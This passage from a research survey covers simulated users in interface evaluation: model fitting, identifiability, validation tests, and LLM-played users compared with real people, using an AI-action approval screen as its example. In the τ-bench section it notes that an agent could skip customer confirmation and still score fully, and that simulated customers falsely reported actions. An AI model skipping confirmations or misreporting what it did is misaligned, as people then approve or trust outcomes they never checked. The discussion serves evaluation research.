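Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, applied this to the menu model of Chen and colleagues. They fitted only the click times of 21 people using eight-item menus. Every draw meant training a new simulated user, which took about six hours, so thousands of draws would have taken too long. They therefore used a version of ABC that uses earlier draws to predict how well untried values will match the data, then simulates values likely to match closely. One hundred draws on 40 processor cores took 20 hours.

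The first fit adjusted only one parameter, the duration of a look. Chen and colleagues had set it by hand at 400 milliseconds, which made the average simulated search last 1.49 seconds, compared with 0.92 seconds for people. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) estimated the duration at 244 milliseconds, which lowered the simulated average to 0.93 seconds. This improves on the hand-set value, but a close match was to be expected because the average time was one of the two summaries used in the fit. On menus that lacked the target, the simulated user took four to six times as long as people did.

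Only a tenth of the trials lacked the target, so those trials had little effect on the overall average. The same problem is worse on the approval screen. Suppose one action in fifty is a violation, and people approve 98% of harmless actions and 40% of violations, or 96.8% overall. A simulated user that approves 97% of everything comes within 0.2 points of the overall rate but overstates the approval rate for violations by 57 points.

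Kangasrääsiö and colleagues then refitted the model so that a single set of parameters had to match the times on both kinds of menu, and added features one at a time:

| Model | Time, target present | Time, target absent | Estimated look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, refitted | 0.77 s | 1.50 s | 210 ms |
| Adds a delay for making the selection | 1.00 s | 1.30 s | 170 ms |
| Adds a chance of remembering the whole menu | 0.98 s | 0.57 s | 290 ms |
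| Adds peripheral vision for meaning | 1.00 s | 0.64 s | 280 ms |
| People | 0.97 s | 0.49 s | |

Memory for the menu made the biggest difference. On menus without the target, it also reduced the number of looks from 6.0 to 1.8, compared with 1.9 for people. This result is better evidence than the times because the researchers did not use the number of looks to fit the model, though they had examined the eye-tracking data when deciding what to add to it.

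The last column shows how much an estimate depends on the rest of the model. The people and their clicks stayed the same, but the estimated duration of a look ranged from 170 to 290 milliseconds. Adding peripheral vision to the model lowered the estimated chance of remembering the menu from 87% to 69%.

### Fitting in moments, and tracking one user live

According to *Amortized Inference with User Simulations* (Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee, 2023), traditional fitting takes hours or days per user. Amortised inference does the slow computation once, in advance. The modeller trains one policy network that takes the user's parameters as an extra input, so it can simulate both forgetful and attentive users. The modeller then simulates many users with known parameters and trains a second network to infer a posterior over those parameters from behaviour. After that, fitting the model to a new person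 takes almost no time.

Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, extended the idea from one model to a family. They trained a network for about a day on one graphics processor, and it can fit more than 14.6 billion configurations of models that predict people's choices and how long they take. A researcher can add or remove a parameter without retraining. On real data from a task of judging whether statements are true, the fitted model's response times were still off by 110 milliseconds on average. Huang and colleagues use the term "theory gap" for the difference between obtaining a posterior and having an adequate model. A wrong model can also disrupt the fitting. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) warns that standard methods of this kind assume a correct model and may fail sharply without one. The network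 was trained only on simulated users, and it will return parameters even for a person who behaves like none of them.

An assistant that adapts to its user during a session needs an estimate that updates after every action. For their forgetful user, Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter. It holds a set of candidate forgetting rates and, nested inside each one, many guesses about what the user now remembers. Each time the user acts, the filter does the following:

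1. It lets every guessed memory decay at its candidate rate.
2. It computes what a user with those memories would believe, and how likely that user would be to take the action just observed.
3. It gives more weight to the guesses, and so to the rates, that made the action likely, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose two models of a user of the approval screen are equally plausible at first. The user forgets 10% of the time in the first model and 60% of the time in the second. We then see the user go back to reread the original instruction. If the probability of rereading is 0.2 under the first model and 0.5 under the second, the probability of the second model rises from 50% to 71%.

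In the maze, the error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps. When the true rate was 0.4, the estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because users with those rates often act alike. The simulated users followed exactly the model that the filter assumed, so the result does not show how well the filter would track a person.

### Different users who behave alike

More data eventually separated 0.4 from 0.6, but some differences never show up in behaviour, however long the log. The forgetful user picks each action with probability proportional to exp(τ × Q), where Q is expected reward and τ is consistency. Doubling every reward doubles Q, and halving τ then cancels the change exactly:

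exp((τ/2) × 2Q) = exp(τ × Q)

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats rescaled rewards as harmless, since the user still prefers the same things in the same order. They are harmless while the screen stays the same, but the scale matters once the team adds something it has not fitted. Suppose the team models a new warning as reducing the reward for approving by one point. With τ = 3, the odds of approving fall by a factor of 20. With doubled rewards and τ = 1.5, which fit the old data equally well, the odds fall by a factor of only 4.5.

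Different combinations of goals and beliefs can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose that opening the details takes 20 seconds and reveals any violation. Ann thinks one action in fifty is a violation and would give up 500 seconds to avoid approving one. Ben thinks one in five hundred is a violation and would give up 5,000 seconds. For both, a check is worth 10 seconds on average, so neither opens the details and their logs are identical. Now the team adds a line saying that one action in fifty is a violation. Ann already believed this, so she still doesn't open the details, but a check is now worth 100 seconds to Ben, so he starts opening them.

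The remedy here is better data. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that watching an agent in a few well-chosen environments can remove this sort of ambiguity about its rewards, provided the agent acts optimally and the observer can choose the environments freely. In *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing* (2023), Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues trained a program on simulated users to choose the experiments that reveal most about a person's parameters. For Ann and Ben, the informative experiment is to tell them the violation rate.

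### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann show that people's goals are even harder to infer from their behaviour because real users do not act optimally. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into actions, including mistaken ones. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A user who approves every prompt may want safe work but be bad at checking it, or may want a clear inbox and be very good at getting one. The user may even want to reject every prompt but always do the opposite of what they want. An observer could not tell these explanations apart even by knowing what the user would do in every possible situation.

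Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably reveal their goals, under any reasonable measure of simplicity. Reversing both the goals and the planner gives an explanation about as short as the original, and among the shortest is the empty explanation that the person's goal is to do whatever they do. They also give qualitative arguments, but no proof, that the explanation we would find sensible is far from the simplest. They conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as reasonable, which observation alone cannot supply.

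They add that this is no reason for despair, because there are many options to explore between assuming only simplicity and assuming that people are rational apart from random noise. People routinely judge one another's goals and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Computational rationality also goes beyond simplicity, by assuming that users do the best they can within stated limits. Assuming a specific bias can help too. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone standing near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person backs away whichever reward is larger and so reveals nothing about the rewards, while an overoptimistic person heads for the larger one and so reveals which it is. This works only if the observer already knows about the optimism. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn the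 planner from data instead. That beat assuming the wrong bias, but approximating the planner with a learnable one lost more accuracy than it gained.

An interface test can leave some of the ambiguity unresolved. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward needs to be identified only as precisely as its use requires. A team that wants to count unsafe approvals can define them by the user's written instruction, as Hossain and colleagues did, without determining what the user secretly wanted. But if the team plans to change what the screen shows Ann and Ben, it has to resolve the difference between them.

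### A ladder of tests

The easiest way to test a fitted model is to simulate users with known parameters, fit the model to their behaviour and check whether the known values come back. The supplementary material for *Amortized Inference with User Simulations* reports this test for a menu model with the same four parameters as the final version by Kangasrääsiö and colleagues. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, the selection delay scored 0.87, memory for the menu 0.82, the duration of a look 0.74 and peripheral vision only 0.33. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues had estimated peripheral vision for five individuals at between 87% and 96%, but with recovery this poor, those estimates may not reflect real differences between the individuals.

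A similar check is whether the data can distinguish one model from another. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) simulated an experiment with each of several candidate models, then tested which candidate best fitted the simulated data. When the fullest model had generated the data, a simpler one often fitted best. A modeller who skips this step may conclude that users have or lack a mechanism when the data cannot show which.

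Next, the model should predict people it was not fitted to. The test has to leave out all the data from some participants, because a model fitted to some of a person's trials can pick up that person's habits. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues found that models fitted to individuals mostly predicted them better than a model of the whole group did, but they fitted and compared the models on the same people. A company has no data on next month's customers, so its model has to predict how widely they will vary.

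The next test uses new tasks on the same interface. A team might fit its simulated user to prompts about email, then predict how people respond to prompts about files. Or it might fit the simulated user when half of all actions are violations, then predict behaviour when one in fifty actions is a violation.

The hardest test is to predict what happens when the interface changes. Design decisions need this prediction because a team choosing between its current approval screen and a new one already knows how people behave on the current one, but not on the new one. Project Ernestine passed such a test for time when its analysts predicted the slowdown without watching anyone use the new workstation. For approvals, a team could fit a simulated user to three of the four designs that Hossain and colleagues tested, then predict the fourth before looking at its results. The short prompt and the consequence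 screen differed by 30.8 points in unsafe approvals, so a model that predicted little difference between them would clearly fail.

*Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* makes predictions of this kind for four keyboard redesigns. When one redesign makes suggestions more accurate, the simulated typists use them more but come to rely on them too much, and the best trade-off is at 60% to 70% accuracy. Another moves the top suggestion into the text field, where a shortcut accepts it, and the simulated typists get faster. These predictions are worth testing because the model had already matched people on several measures and also worked for keyboards without suggestions. The second result is limited support, though, because removing a familiar feature is a milder change than adding one nobody has used.

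### Why matching the past is not enough

A model can reproduce every past record and still mispredict the effect of a change. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that language models had written to simulate work processes. In one set of records, every loan applicant spent exactly one day on a form. The program used a fixed duration of one day instead of reading the recorded durations, so it matched the records perfectly. When one applicant's time was changed to a second, the program still added a day. Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers to what-if questions, and 207 of those came from programs that had reproduced the relevant history.

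We can't use a log to check whether a simulated user forgets at the right rate if every screen in the log displayed the original instruction, because nobody had to remember it. If a new design moves the instruction to a second page, that rate may determine the test result.

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues caught most of the errors by replacing the input in question with another case and checking that the output changed as the rules required. This left 5 wrong answers, while they still trusted 80.1% of all answers. A team can use the same method by hiding the instruction and checking whether its simulated user approves more violations. This would expose a model that ignores the instruction altogether, but would not show that the size of the change is right. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues could get the correct answers from simulators that had been checked separately, but the correct answer for a person's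 behaviour has to come from people.

Old records are more useful when the assistant changes but the screen stays the same. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) shows that if users respond only to the conversation so far and to their own state of mind, the assistant's action probabilities cancel out of the formula for the user's next response. In that case, data collected with the old assistant still describe how users respond to a given history, though a new assistant may produce histories that the data hardly cover. It also warns against giving a simulator the outcome in advance, for instance by asking for a user who will end up approving the violation. The outcome depends partly on what the assistant does, so fixing it spoils the test of the assistant.

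### The people an average hides

Simulated users often vary less than real people do. Rafaq, Hassan and Muzaffar (2026), in *Thermodynamic Human-Computer Interaction*, note in a review of earlier work that this is typically true of users simulated with muscles and joints. One cause is that modellers often fit a single set of parameters, so the simulated users differ only by chance. Another is that they train each simulated user until it has mastered the task, which excludes anyone who is still confused. The human data can also cover too few kinds of people. Shi and colleagues limit their typing model to skilled typists, and Rawshan and colleagues left out the 300 people who failed their comprehension check.

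An average approval rate can look safe even when some users are at risk. If nine in ten users approve 4% of violating actions and the tenth approves 54%, the average is 9%, which is within the 10% margin of the sample claim. A simulated population in which everyone approves 9% would match that average but hide the users who most need a better screen.

A simulated user with average parameters does not behave like the average user. Suppose half of all users never forget and the other half lose each memory with probability 0.8 at every step. After four steps, about 50% of users still remember a given fact, but a simulated user with the average forgetting rate of 0.4 has a 13% chance of remembering it.

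Kangasrääsiö and colleagues found that their group model's errors tended to be larger for people further from the average. Even an individual model did poorly for the most unusual of the five people they fitted. That person looked at more items when the target was missing than when it was there, perhaps because they were unusually careful, and no values of the two parameters the researchers varied could reproduce this behaviour. The word-suggestion model captures some of this variation between people by adding parameters for spelling ability and for how much a person likes to rely on suggestions.

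When a language model plays the user, a written description of the person replaces fitted parameters. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) consider these descriptions a neglected limit on how faithful simulations can be. They write a description from a real conversation, have the simulator use it to replay the user's side, and compare the result with the original. Across 700 conversations, descriptions from a small model trained to write them produced more faithful simulated users than GPT-5.5's descriptions did.

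The model cannot represent some people. A blind user who hears the approval prompt through a screen reader does not look at it, so widening the range of look durations will not represent that person. The modeller has to describe a different way of perceiving the screen and different actions, then fit them to people who work that way. A general sample may not include any such people. A group that makes up 2% of users has a 65% chance of being absent from a random sample of 21 people, the number in the menu study.

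## Users played by language models

When a language model plays the user, the designer writes a few sentences about an invented person, called a persona, instead of fitting parameters. The model can read whatever an assistant writes and act on screens it has never seen, so writing a persona is the quickest way to get a simulated user for an approval screen.

### From a description to a click

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *UXAgent*, describe a system that runs simulated usability tests on working websites. The researcher supplies one example persona and the desired mix of people, such as the share on low incomes, and the system writes the other personas. Each simulated user then gets a goal and a web browser, and repeats four steps:

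1. Perception: a program reduces the page to its text, links, buttons and form fields. The model goes through these from top to bottom and writes a note about each part.
2. Memory: the notes go into a store. The program ranks them by importance to the goal, relevance to the current step and how recent they are, and gives the model the highest-ranked ones.
3. Planning: the model updates a short plan and gives a reason for the next step.
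4. Action: the model turns that step into a command, such as clicking, typing, going back or ending the session.

A slower process runs in parallel, in which the model reflects on the session so far and produces stray thoughts to imitate a wandering mind. Afterwards, the researcher can replay the session and interview the simulated user in a chat window loaded with its memories.

Lu and colleagues told 60 simulated users to buy a jacket from a mock online shop, and 45 did. Five usability researchers then reviewed the results as if the study were their own. One noticed that simulated users with non-binary personas bought less often, and saw in the log that one of them had searched for a unisex jacket, viewed a women's jacket and left without buying. The shop may stock too few unisex jackets, but another reviewer suspected that the language model was stereotyping shoppers by gender. Lu and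 colleagues had no human shoppers for comparison, so we cannot tell from their data whether either explanation is right.

Lu and colleagues offer simulated users as a pilot study, not a replacement for human participants. The pilot can expose flaws in a test before researchers use scarce participants on it. One reviewer found, for example, that the study counted actions without recording what kind they were. A pilot of the approval screen might similarly reveal that the team had forgotten to log whether users opened the details. It could not show whether people notice a warning, such as a red border around a dangerous request, because the system removes images, colours and visual layout from what the model receives.

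### Customers with hidden instructions

In the conversational version, the simulated user only exchanges messages with an assistant and has no screen. The best-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes Davis as in debt, sad and "very brief".

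The agent cannot see this instruction, and the customer cannot see the agent's database lookups. The conversation ends when the customer model produces a stop marker. A program then checks that the shop's database ended in the one correct state and that the agent told the customer both amounts.

Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until it allowed only one correct outcome. This makes scoring objective, but it also means that the simulated customer's goal never changes. Yao and colleagues also point out that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it and still get full marks. Skipping that confirmation would be a serious fault on an approval screen.

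*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone-support tasks in which the customer, played by a language model, has a simulated phone. To turn off airplane mode, the model has to operate a switch, and the phone then shows its true state. Reviewers who read the conversations found mistakes by the simulated customer in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones, but only 16% of phone-support ones. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the phone, which leaves the model less room to improvise. A simulated user of the approval screen should therefore probably operate a working screen rather than only describe what it would do.

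Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, graded the simulated customers themselves. Seven language models played the customer in 375 tasks, always with the same agent, GPT-5.5. Another language model wrote several checks for each task from the customer's private instructions, and a customer passed only if it met all of them. The best model passed in 86% of conversations and the worst in 60%. Their mistakes included:

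- Leaking information: one customer opened the conversation with its name and phone number, although its instructions said to wait until asked. This was the most common kind of failure, with 480 cases.
- Inventing facts: one customer announced that it was turning off airplane mode but never touched the switch. Another said a picture message had gone through when its last check had shown a failure.
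- Abandoning the goal: some customers stopped early or accepted an outcome they had been told to refuse. There were only 134 such cases, but the agent's success rate was about 52 points lower when they occurred.

When the simulated customer leaked information, the success rate fell by only about 4 points on average, so a team that watched the success rate alone would hardly notice the leaks. They still made the test easier, because successful agents made about one fewer lookup or change when the customer volunteered information. The customer broke its instructions in 24.4% of the successful conversations. When only the model playing the customer changed, the same agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%.

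The grading was also imperfect. In 54 phone-support conversations, the simulated customer failed to take a required action, but 23 of these conversations passed every check. The checks also measure whether the simulated customer follows instructions, not whether it behaves like a real customer, who might well open with a name and phone number. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examine how closely simulated customers resemble human ones.

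Each of these mistakes could make an approval screen look safer than it is. Suppose the simulated accountant's instructions limit the auditor to summary totals. If the accountant repeats this limit just before the assistant prepares the file, the assistant may correct itself, and no violation reaches the screen. If the accountant falsely reports opening the details, an analyst who relies on that report will overestimate how often users check. If it ends the session before the last prompt appears, the team may record a session with no unsafe approvals.

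### COGENT: a user in separate parts

A model told to act frustrated will write frustrated sentences, but its actions may not change. Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, a project from Stanford and Microsoft, address this by dividing the simulated user into five modules. Most of their processes run on a language model, GPT-5.4, and each receives only certain information. On the approval screen, one cycle would go as follows:

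1. Observation takes a screenshot.
2. Cognition selects what this user notices and masks the rest of the image. It then retrieves relevant memories and forms an interpretation of the situation, which may be wrong.
3. Control judges whether the task is finished and updates states such as frustration, a step called appraisal. It then sets an intention, or decides to rest, ask for help or give up.
4. Action reasoning proposes several actions, drawn from remembered procedures, visible controls and exploration, and picks one.
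5. Execution finds the chosen button on the original screenshot and clicks it.

If the second step misses the recipient's name, the later steps cannot use it to decide whether to approve. The team can read the records passed between modules to see where the name was lost.

Chi and colleagues demonstrate the design with six pairs of runs, making one edit to the simulated user in each pair. In one pair, the user had to open a file manager from a row of unfamiliar icons. With an empty memory it took six attempts, but with notes about the icons and a stored procedure it succeeded on the first click. When a report was unavailable at first, a user with low initial frustration tried again and got it, while one with high initial frustration tried once and decided to ask for help. Raising a trait called carefulness made the user review an appointment request before submitting it. The other edits added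 a keyboard shortcut to memory, changed how the cursor moved, and simulated colour blindness. Chi and colleagues chose these examples during development and ran each condition once. The examples show that an edit can change behaviour, but not how reliably it does so or whether people would change in the same way.

They also compared COGENT with recorded human behaviour. The main baseline was a computer-use agent (a model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard) prompted to simulate a human user. A second baseline proposed five actions at each step and took a majority vote, so that it used about as many model calls as COGENT.

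| Measure | COGENT | Prompted agent | Prompted agent with five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with the recorded human action | 59.8% | 53.7% | not tested |
| Distance from human action sequences (0 is identical) | 0.511 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| Distance relative to that between two people | 2.02 | 2.15 | 1.89 |

The first row comes from 100 desktop tasks with 1,208 recorded actions. At each step, the model was given what the person had seen and predicted what the person did next. COGENT led by 6 points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.2), but some of that lead may come from its extra model calls. For 82 of the actions, the researchers had listed workable alternatives. On these, COGENT predicted a workable action 61% of the time, but only 32% of those workable predictions matched the person's choice. These actions are the better test of a simulated user, because knowing how to do the task is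 not enough to predict which workable action the person chose.

For the other two rows, the simulated users carried out 43 Windows tasks themselves. The distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into another, divided by the length of the shorter sequence. It compares only types of action, such as a click or a scroll, and ignores any actions after the point where the shorter sequence ends. In the last row, 1 would mean that the simulated user differs from a person about as much as two people differ from each other. COGENT differs about twice as much, and its differences from the two baselines on this measure are not statistically significant. However, it came closer than either baseline to the overall mix of action types that people used.

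Chi and colleagues then tested whether the simulated states behave like human ones, using reports from 42 people and one simulated run. States such as effort and frustration rose and fell together much as they do in people, perhaps partly because the language model has learned how the words relate. But people who felt more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard (a standardised effect of −0.135), while COGENT switched more (+0.078). The estimate for COGENT comes from only 22 tasks, has an interval from −0.447 to 0.545, and became −0.056 after adjustment for progress through the session. The reversal may therefore be chance, but the run provides no good evidence that COGENT responds to time pressure as people do, so a team could not rely on it to show how a hurried user treats an approval prompt.

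A module called memory does not necessarily limit what the simulated user remembers, either. In a further set of runs on the recorded actions, removing the working memory carried between steps lowered exact agreement only from 57.3% to 56.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model could still see up to two previous screens and actions, and its long-term memory was empty to begin with. By contrast, the rate of forgetting determined the whole strategy of Zhu and colleagues' forgetful user.

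### Training agents to rate usability

In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) train agents to explore a website and give it a usability score from 0 to 100. No large collection of websites with known faults existed, so they made one. A coding agent produced 879 working imitations of popular websites, then 1,707 damaged versions that each broke one of eight design principles, such as giving feedback after every action or letting users reverse what they have done. Three of the researchers checked 47 sites without knowing which were damaged, and in 75% of cases all three judged the damaged version less usable. Seventeen people with design training or experience also each compared 30 pairs of undamaged sites.

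Nobody knows the true scores of these sites, so the training only requires the better site to score higher by some margin. Suppose the margin is 20 and the agent scores a site at 62 and its damaged version at 58. The procedure keeps the midpoint of 60 and sets the targets at 70 and 50. It then discards the sessions in which the agent got stuck or explored too little, and trains the agent on the remaining sessions whose scores came closest to the targets.

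On a measure where 1 means the scores perfectly separate better sites from worse ones, the best agent reached 0.632 for deliberate faults, up from about 0.38 before training, and 0.607 for the designers' preferences. The designers agreed with one another only weakly (0.308, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so no agent could have matched them all.

The agents also explained their scores. The researchers gave each complaint 1 point if it was valid, half a point if it described something that happened to the agent but would not trouble a person, and 0 if it was invented. Training raised the average from 0.44 to 0.62 on the imitation sites, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 on real ones, where agents sometimes reported a login check as a usability fault.

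Gao and colleagues intend the scores as early feedback, before designers involve people. A general usability score could even mislead a team choosing an approval screen. People answered Hossain and colleagues' short prompt fastest but also approved the most unsafe actions on it, and an agent might well rate that prompt highly because it is quick to answer.

### Knowing more than the user

Raw invoice rows reveal more than summary totals, and a language model can take this into account without being given the fact, unlike a boundedly rational simulated user. That helps when the person it simulates would know this too. If it simulates a new accountant who wouldn't, it may reject a file that the real accountant would approve.

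In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six language models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken, and told each model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes. The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while the models answered between 95.6% and 98.5% correctly. The models' scores varied so little that random guessing came closer to the pupils' distribution than any of the models did. More capable models tended to be less realistic. With the same prompt, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite scored 97.2% and the stronger Gemini-3.7-Flash 98.5%, so upgrading the model can change a simulated user even when the user's description stays the same.

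*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this "competence leakage" in simulated pupils, and it can be hard to detect by asking the simulated user what it knows. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told personas that they had never heard of a certain product or organisation, and the personas never claimed to know it when asked. Yet on a seven-point scale they rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher than made-up items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. Some of the gap may come from the names themselves, since a real name can sound more trustworthy even to a person who has never heard it. Still, a simulated accountant's statement that it knows nothing about invoices is poor evidence that it will act as if it knows nothing about them.

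A team can write in a prompt that the accountant is tired and has already approved 39 requests, but the prompt contains no rate of forgetting or measure of reading effort that the team could fit to data from people. Balog and Bakken add a number that can be fitted, C. Their simulator first extracts at most C statements from the text, then answers the questions from those statements alone. This brought the results of several language models closer to the pupils'. For an approval screen, a team could estimate C from people's decisions on one design and keep it fixed when testing another. A low C might make the simulated accountant miss that the file contains raw invoice rows. But if it keeps that fact, the model will still infer its significance better than a new accountant would.

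## How simulated users compare with real ones

The most direct way to check a simulated user is to run the same study with people and with simulated users, then compare the results. Researchers did this several times in 2025 and 2026 with users played by language models.

### Patients who describe their symptoms too well

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best of five responses to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Most discussed the problem with one of three language models, while a control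 group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a web search.

The researchers also ran a version in which a language model, instead of a person, played the patient. They instructed it to use everyday language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. It discussed each scenario ten times with each of the three assistants, making 300 conversations.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
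|---|---|---|
| Assistants alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the assistants | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the assistants | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The assistants date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models know. The relevant finding is the gap between the simulated patients and the people, which is at least 26 points for naming a condition and 13 for choosing a response. Testing with simulated patients alone would also have missed the study's main result, that the chatbots did not help. The control group chose the best response about as often as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

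In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message lacked information the assistant needed, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The assistants named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers. A language model that plays the user with the whole scenario in its prompt is less likely to make either mistake.

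If simulated patients differed from real people by a constant amount, a tester could subtract the difference. Bean and colleagues therefore checked whether the scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for people. They found no relationship for naming conditions. For choosing a response, people did only 2 to 3 points better on scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better, and that relationship was clearly above zero for only one of the three assistants.

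One reason is that the simulated patients hardly varied. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten chose the best response or none did. Because most scores were therefore 0% or 100%, the relationship with human scores is flattened, and the simulation may have ranked the scenarios somewhat better than these slopes suggest. The lack of variation cannot explain the complete lack of a relationship for conditions.

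The researchers added the simulation after registering their study plan and tried only one prompt for the patient. Their participants were also imagining an illness, and somebody in real pain might describe it differently. Even so, the result is a serious warning about testing the approval screen with simulated users. A simulated accountant has the instruction about summary totals in its prompt for every decision, but a real one may have given that instruction an hour ago and no longer have it in mind.

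### Real people in the customer's place

In τ-bench, a person can replace the simulated customer while the tasks and the agent stay the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports results from 451 people in the United States who did this and together covered all 165 airline and retail tasks three times. It also reports results on the same tasks from 31 simulated customers, each played by a different model.

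To compare the two, they counted features of the customers' messages, such as how many were polite. If a feature has the value M for a simulator and H for people, its similarity score is:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48. The overall index of how closely simulated users match real ones averages six parts. Four describe behaviour (style, sharing of information, clarification and reactions to errors), one compares how often the agent succeeded, and one compares customers' ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

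The simulated customers cooperated more than real ones, revealed more at once and complained less. About 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person replied "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in polite full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and the conversation took three turns.

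Another pair of conversations more closely resembles the approval screen. The customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent was looking at a different booking. The human customer twice answered "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised for the confusion and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had found. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate a pattern, so the examples do not show how often simulated customers approve the wrong thing.

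Telling the simulator to behave differently did not solve the problem. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors, then tested it on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real users. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for real users, and displays of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

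People's own judgements were also imperfect. In 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, the human customer thought the task had succeeded. Some of τ-bench's scoring is faulty, but where it was right, these customers left satisfied with a wrong booking or order, which is a silent fault. A simulated user that reported the same satisfaction would be realistic, but a team that relied on its report would miss the fault.

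A language model filtered the human data, discarding conversations in which it judged that participants had not played their role well enough. In a hand-checked sample, it rejected 6 of 40 good conversations. If it tended to reject people who were vague or forgetful, the index understates how much real customers differ from simulated ones.

### Which way the results lean

*Lost in Simulation* reports a second comparison of this kind, using τ-bench's retail tasks and an older agent, GPT-4o. The researchers first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

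The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Participants worked on 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were based on how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs.

| | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* | *Lost in Simulation* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | 165, airline and retail | 18, retail, balanced by difficulty |
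| Success with people in the US | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Success with simulated customers | up to 77.8% | 50% on average, by design |

Both studies found simulated customers to be polite two or three times as often as people, but they differ on how this affects the results. In the first, most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people. Four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation made it look worse, which the researchers attributed to the models' trouble following complex instructions. In the second, simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. With people in the US, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation.

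Some of that second pattern is probably chance. A task that the agent completes one time in five will still fail five simulated runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 is 0.33), and will then look easier when anyone else tries it. But the two studies also used different agents, tasks and simulators, so there is no reason to expect the errors to run in the same direction. A tester cannot assume that simulated results are always too high and subtract a fixed amount.

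Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with real speakers of Standard American English, close to the simulated average of 50%, but the simulation was off by an average of 11.7 percentage points at each level.

The size of the error depended on who the people were. These are the figures for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country:

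| Group | Agent's success | Average error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
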